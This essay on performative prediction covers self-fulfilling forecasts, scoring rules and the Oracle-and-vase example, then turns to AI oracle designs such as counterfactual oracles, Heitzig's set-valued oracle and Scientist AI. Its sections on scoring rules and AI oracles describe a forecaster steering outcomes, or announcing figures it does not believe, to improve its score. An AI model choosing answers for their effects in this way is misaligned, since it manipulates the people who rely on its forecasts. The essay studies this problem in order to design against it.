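Economists would call the Oracle's unspoken forecast about the candy a private prediction, one that the people it concerns never hear. A public prediction reaches people who can affect the outcome. Most forecasters who matter have to make public predictions, because a central bank or a polling firm is of little use if it doesn't publish its forecasts.

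In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority changes what people do, and so changes the economy it was meant to describe. The paper gives traffic apps as a modern example. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

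Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) in *The Predictability of Social Events* and one by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. All three argued that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to a forecast by looking for an announcement that equals the outcome it will cause. This is called a self-consistent prediction, or fixed point. At least one exists if the outcome varies continuously with the announcement, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

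Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The horizontal distance is the announced probability, from 0 to 1, and the height is the probability that results. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announcement is correct.

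This proof doesn't cover Ismael's contrary box, because the box's response jumps. Nor does it cover a Neo who would break the vase whenever he heard a chance below 50% and leave it alone otherwise. No single forecast would be right for him. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster doesn't need continuity if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. With the contrary Neo, it could toss a coin on each visit to decide whether to announce 49% or 51%. Over many visits, its forecasts would average about 50%, and about half the vases would break. Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can find such predictions efficiently by announcing forecasts and recording the outcomes.

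These forecasts can be accurate on average and still useless. The contrary Neo always breaks the vase after hearing 49% and never after hearing 51%, so two almost identical forecasts are followed by opposite results. Perdomo proves that predictions can pass very demanding tests of average accuracy while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

The 1954 result has limits even without people who try to defy the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Where correct public predictions do exist, there may be several.

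### Three correct forecasts for one vase

To see why that matters, suppose the Oracle tells Neo the probability that he will break the vase, and a high figure makes him nervous and therefore clumsy. Call the announced probability *p* and the resulting probability *f*(*p*). For any *p* up to 0.3, Neo stays calm and *f*(*p*) is 0.1. Between 0.3 and 0.7, *f*(*p*) rises linearly and equals 2*p* − 0.5. From 0.7 upwards, it stays at 0.9. The silent baseline, the probability if she announces nothing, is 0.1.

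| The Oracle announces | The chance becomes | Is she right? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |

The forecast of 0.5 is correct but unstable. If she revises her forecast to match each result, starting at 0.6 takes her to 0.7 and then 0.9, while starting at 0.4 takes her to 0.3 and then 0.1.

The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both stable and both correct, so aiming for accuracy doesn't tell the Oracle which to announce. But the vase is much more likely to break if she announces 0.9. If she does, she has in effect chosen the broken vase, even though she can truthfully say that she only reported the odds.

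Scoring her forecasts doesn't solve the problem. A common method penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the announced probability and what happened, counting a breakage as 1 and an intact vase as 0. In the example, the average penalty is 0.09 for announcing either 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.25 for announcing 0.5. If Neo were slightly clumsier, so that the line rose to 0.95 instead of 0.9, announcing 0.95 would be correct and the average penalty for it would be only about 0.05, because the outcome would be more certain. A forecaster that cared only about its score would then prefer the vase broken.

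Scoring rules of this kind reward honesty when forecasts don't affect outcomes. When forecasts do affect outcomes, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring forecast is usually not self-consistent, so the forecaster does best by announcing a number it doesn't believe. For questions with two possible answers, such as whether a vase breaks, they showed that scoring rules can be designed to bring the best forecast as close as desired to an honest one, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers.

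Machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a system can reduce its errors by learning, which means fitting its predictions to people as they are, or by steering, which means moving people towards behavior that is easier to predict. A video site that shows viewers what it expects them to like may be doing either, and a low error rate is consistent with both.

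### Oracles that nobody reads

The same difficulty arises for AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. They are appealing because they seem safer than systems that can act. But their answers still affect the world, and a very capable oracle might choose its answers for their effects.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke made an early proposal called the "counterfactual oracle". A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. After the event, an automatic system compares the outcome with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. It therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

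That is the silent baseline, so a counterfactual oracle answers the question the Oracle asks Neo. The erasures also give it real cases in which no one read its answer, which the Oracle's visions or memories might not include. But the silence must be complete. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer.

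Their simulation shows the drawback of the design. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. When people see a forecast, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast figure. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, a published forecast of 6 changes its profit to 4.2 plus 3.6, which is 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong, because profit would then be 8.88. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for forecasts that people read.

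Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to forecasting what would happen if the answer were never read. Someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so such a forecast correctly describes the wrong world. The strength of this objection depends on the case. An investor who hears 6 and then sees 7.8 can fairly complain, but Neo couldn't, because in the vase example the silent baseline of 0.1 is still correct when announced.

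### Taking away the choice

When an oracle predicts what will happen after people read its answer, several answers can be correct, so something has to choose one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, assign that choice to a separate layer of software. Their predictor, Scientist AI, estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The outer layer then picks an announcement using explicit criteria that people can audit, and these may favor the safer one. For example, if a broken vase counted as harm, the layer would announce a 0.1 chance of the vase breaking.

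Heitzig would rather leave the oracle no choice of forecast, so his oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. The set must include the probability of the event if the oracle says nothing. If someone takes any part of the set and acts as though that part were the whole answer, the resulting probability must also be in the set. If several sets meet these conditions, the oracle reports the smallest.

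The rule is simple to apply when the answer has to be an unbroken range and people's reactions meet three conditions. A higher forecast must never lower the probability, the response must not jump, and hearing a range must not provoke a more extreme reaction than the single values in it would. The oracle starts with the baseline, which is the probability if it says nothing, and works out what the probability would become if it announced that figure. It repeats this with each new result until the figures settle. The answer is the range from the baseline to the figure they settle on.

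In the vase example, the figures settle at once because the baseline is 0.1 and announcing 0.1 produces 0.1, so the oracle reports just 0.1. If the baseline had been 0.4, the figures would have gone from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.1, and the oracle would have reported a range from 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig extends the method to quantities other than probabilities. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, it would give a range from 6 to 10.5.

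This rule ignores the forecast of 0.9, although it is as correct as 0.1. Heitzig defends leaving it out, arguing that a person who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting the forecast would never reach 0.9. He also offers an even-handed version, which must include every self-consistent forecast. For the vase, it gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which would be of little help to Neo.

Heitzig accepts that choosing between the two versions is a real decision, but he proposes that the oracle's designers make it instead of the oracle, before they know the question. This is an improvement if the worry is that a capable system might learn to favor certain outcomes. His oracle would still need reliable answers to many questions like the one in the film, about how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. As Heitzig notes, events only test the announcement that the oracle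 actually gave.

### What people do when they hear of a prediction

Experiments can answer some of these questions, at least for groups. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone.

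The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find it full. Like Neo when the Oracle offers him candy, participants knew that a prediction existed but not what it was.

In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the sure dollar. In a control group of another 100, where a random wheel determined what went into Box B, 26 did. The gap was larger in the second study, which had 601 participants: 45% gave up the dollar with an AI they hadn't interacted with and 42% after chatting with one, compared with 15.3% with a random device. No AI had predicted anything, and in the first study the program always filled Box B, so only the belief in a predictor changed people's choices.

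Participants' views about free will and determinism had no detectable connection with what they chose. When Naito and Shirado described similar choices in everyday settings, such as job interviews, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

In the fourth study, participants repeated the task for five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For about half of the 201 participants, the AI predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest, that they would take both. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado see this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

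This counts as a self-fulfilling prediction under a broad causal definition, but growing faith in the AI doesn't seem to be the reason. Participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout. The improvement in its actual accuracy came from the group for whom it always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Anyone in that group who took Box B alone got nothing, and had an obvious reason to take both next time. This study also had no random device for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the change depended on people thinking an AI was involved.

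The first two studies allow a comparison that Neo can't make, because they randomly assigned many people to each condition, including a control group. If the Oracle warned a hundred visitors about the vase and said nothing to another hundred, she would learn how much her warning raised the risk on average, but not which of the warned visitors would have broken it anyway. Similarly, in the first study, about 15 more people gave up the dollar in the AI group than in the control group, but the data don't identify those 15.

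### When a correct forecast misleads

Forecasters outside laboratories often have no control group, so a good record can hide the effects of their forecasts. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss an employment office that scores people who have just lost their jobs on their risk of long-term unemployment. If caseworkers regard high-risk people as hopeless and give the scarce places on training courses to others, the high-risk people are more likely to stay out of work, and the scores look accurate. Yet in Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin had studied earlier, high-risk people stood to gain most from the most effective courses but had been less likely to get them.

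Zezulka and Genin also argue that self-consistency is the wrong goal when people use forecasts to make decisions. Their example is a hospital algorithm that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well in the past because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors trusted the low score and sent them home, more of them would die, making the forecast wrong. A forecaster who wanted only to be right could announce a middling risk, which might lead to middling care and middling results. That forecast would be accurate, but patients would be worse off than if the forecaster had warned of a high risk.

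They recommend forecasting what would happen under each available decision, such as with and without hospital treatment. Heitzig's objection has less force here because the doctor reading the forecast can still choose either course. Before speaking, the Oracle would have to consider two probabilities that Neo breaks the vase, 0.1 if she keeps quiet and 0.9 if she announces 0.9.

Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling predictions the more insidious of the two kinds of failure. Doctors can see that something has gone wrong when patients rated low-risk start to die, but if people rated high-risk stay unemployed, officials may take the fulfilled prediction as evidence that nothing else was possible. If the Oracle told a hundred Neos that they had a 0.9 chance of breaking the vase, about ninety would break it and her forecast would be accurate, even though only about ten would have broken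 it if she had said nothing.
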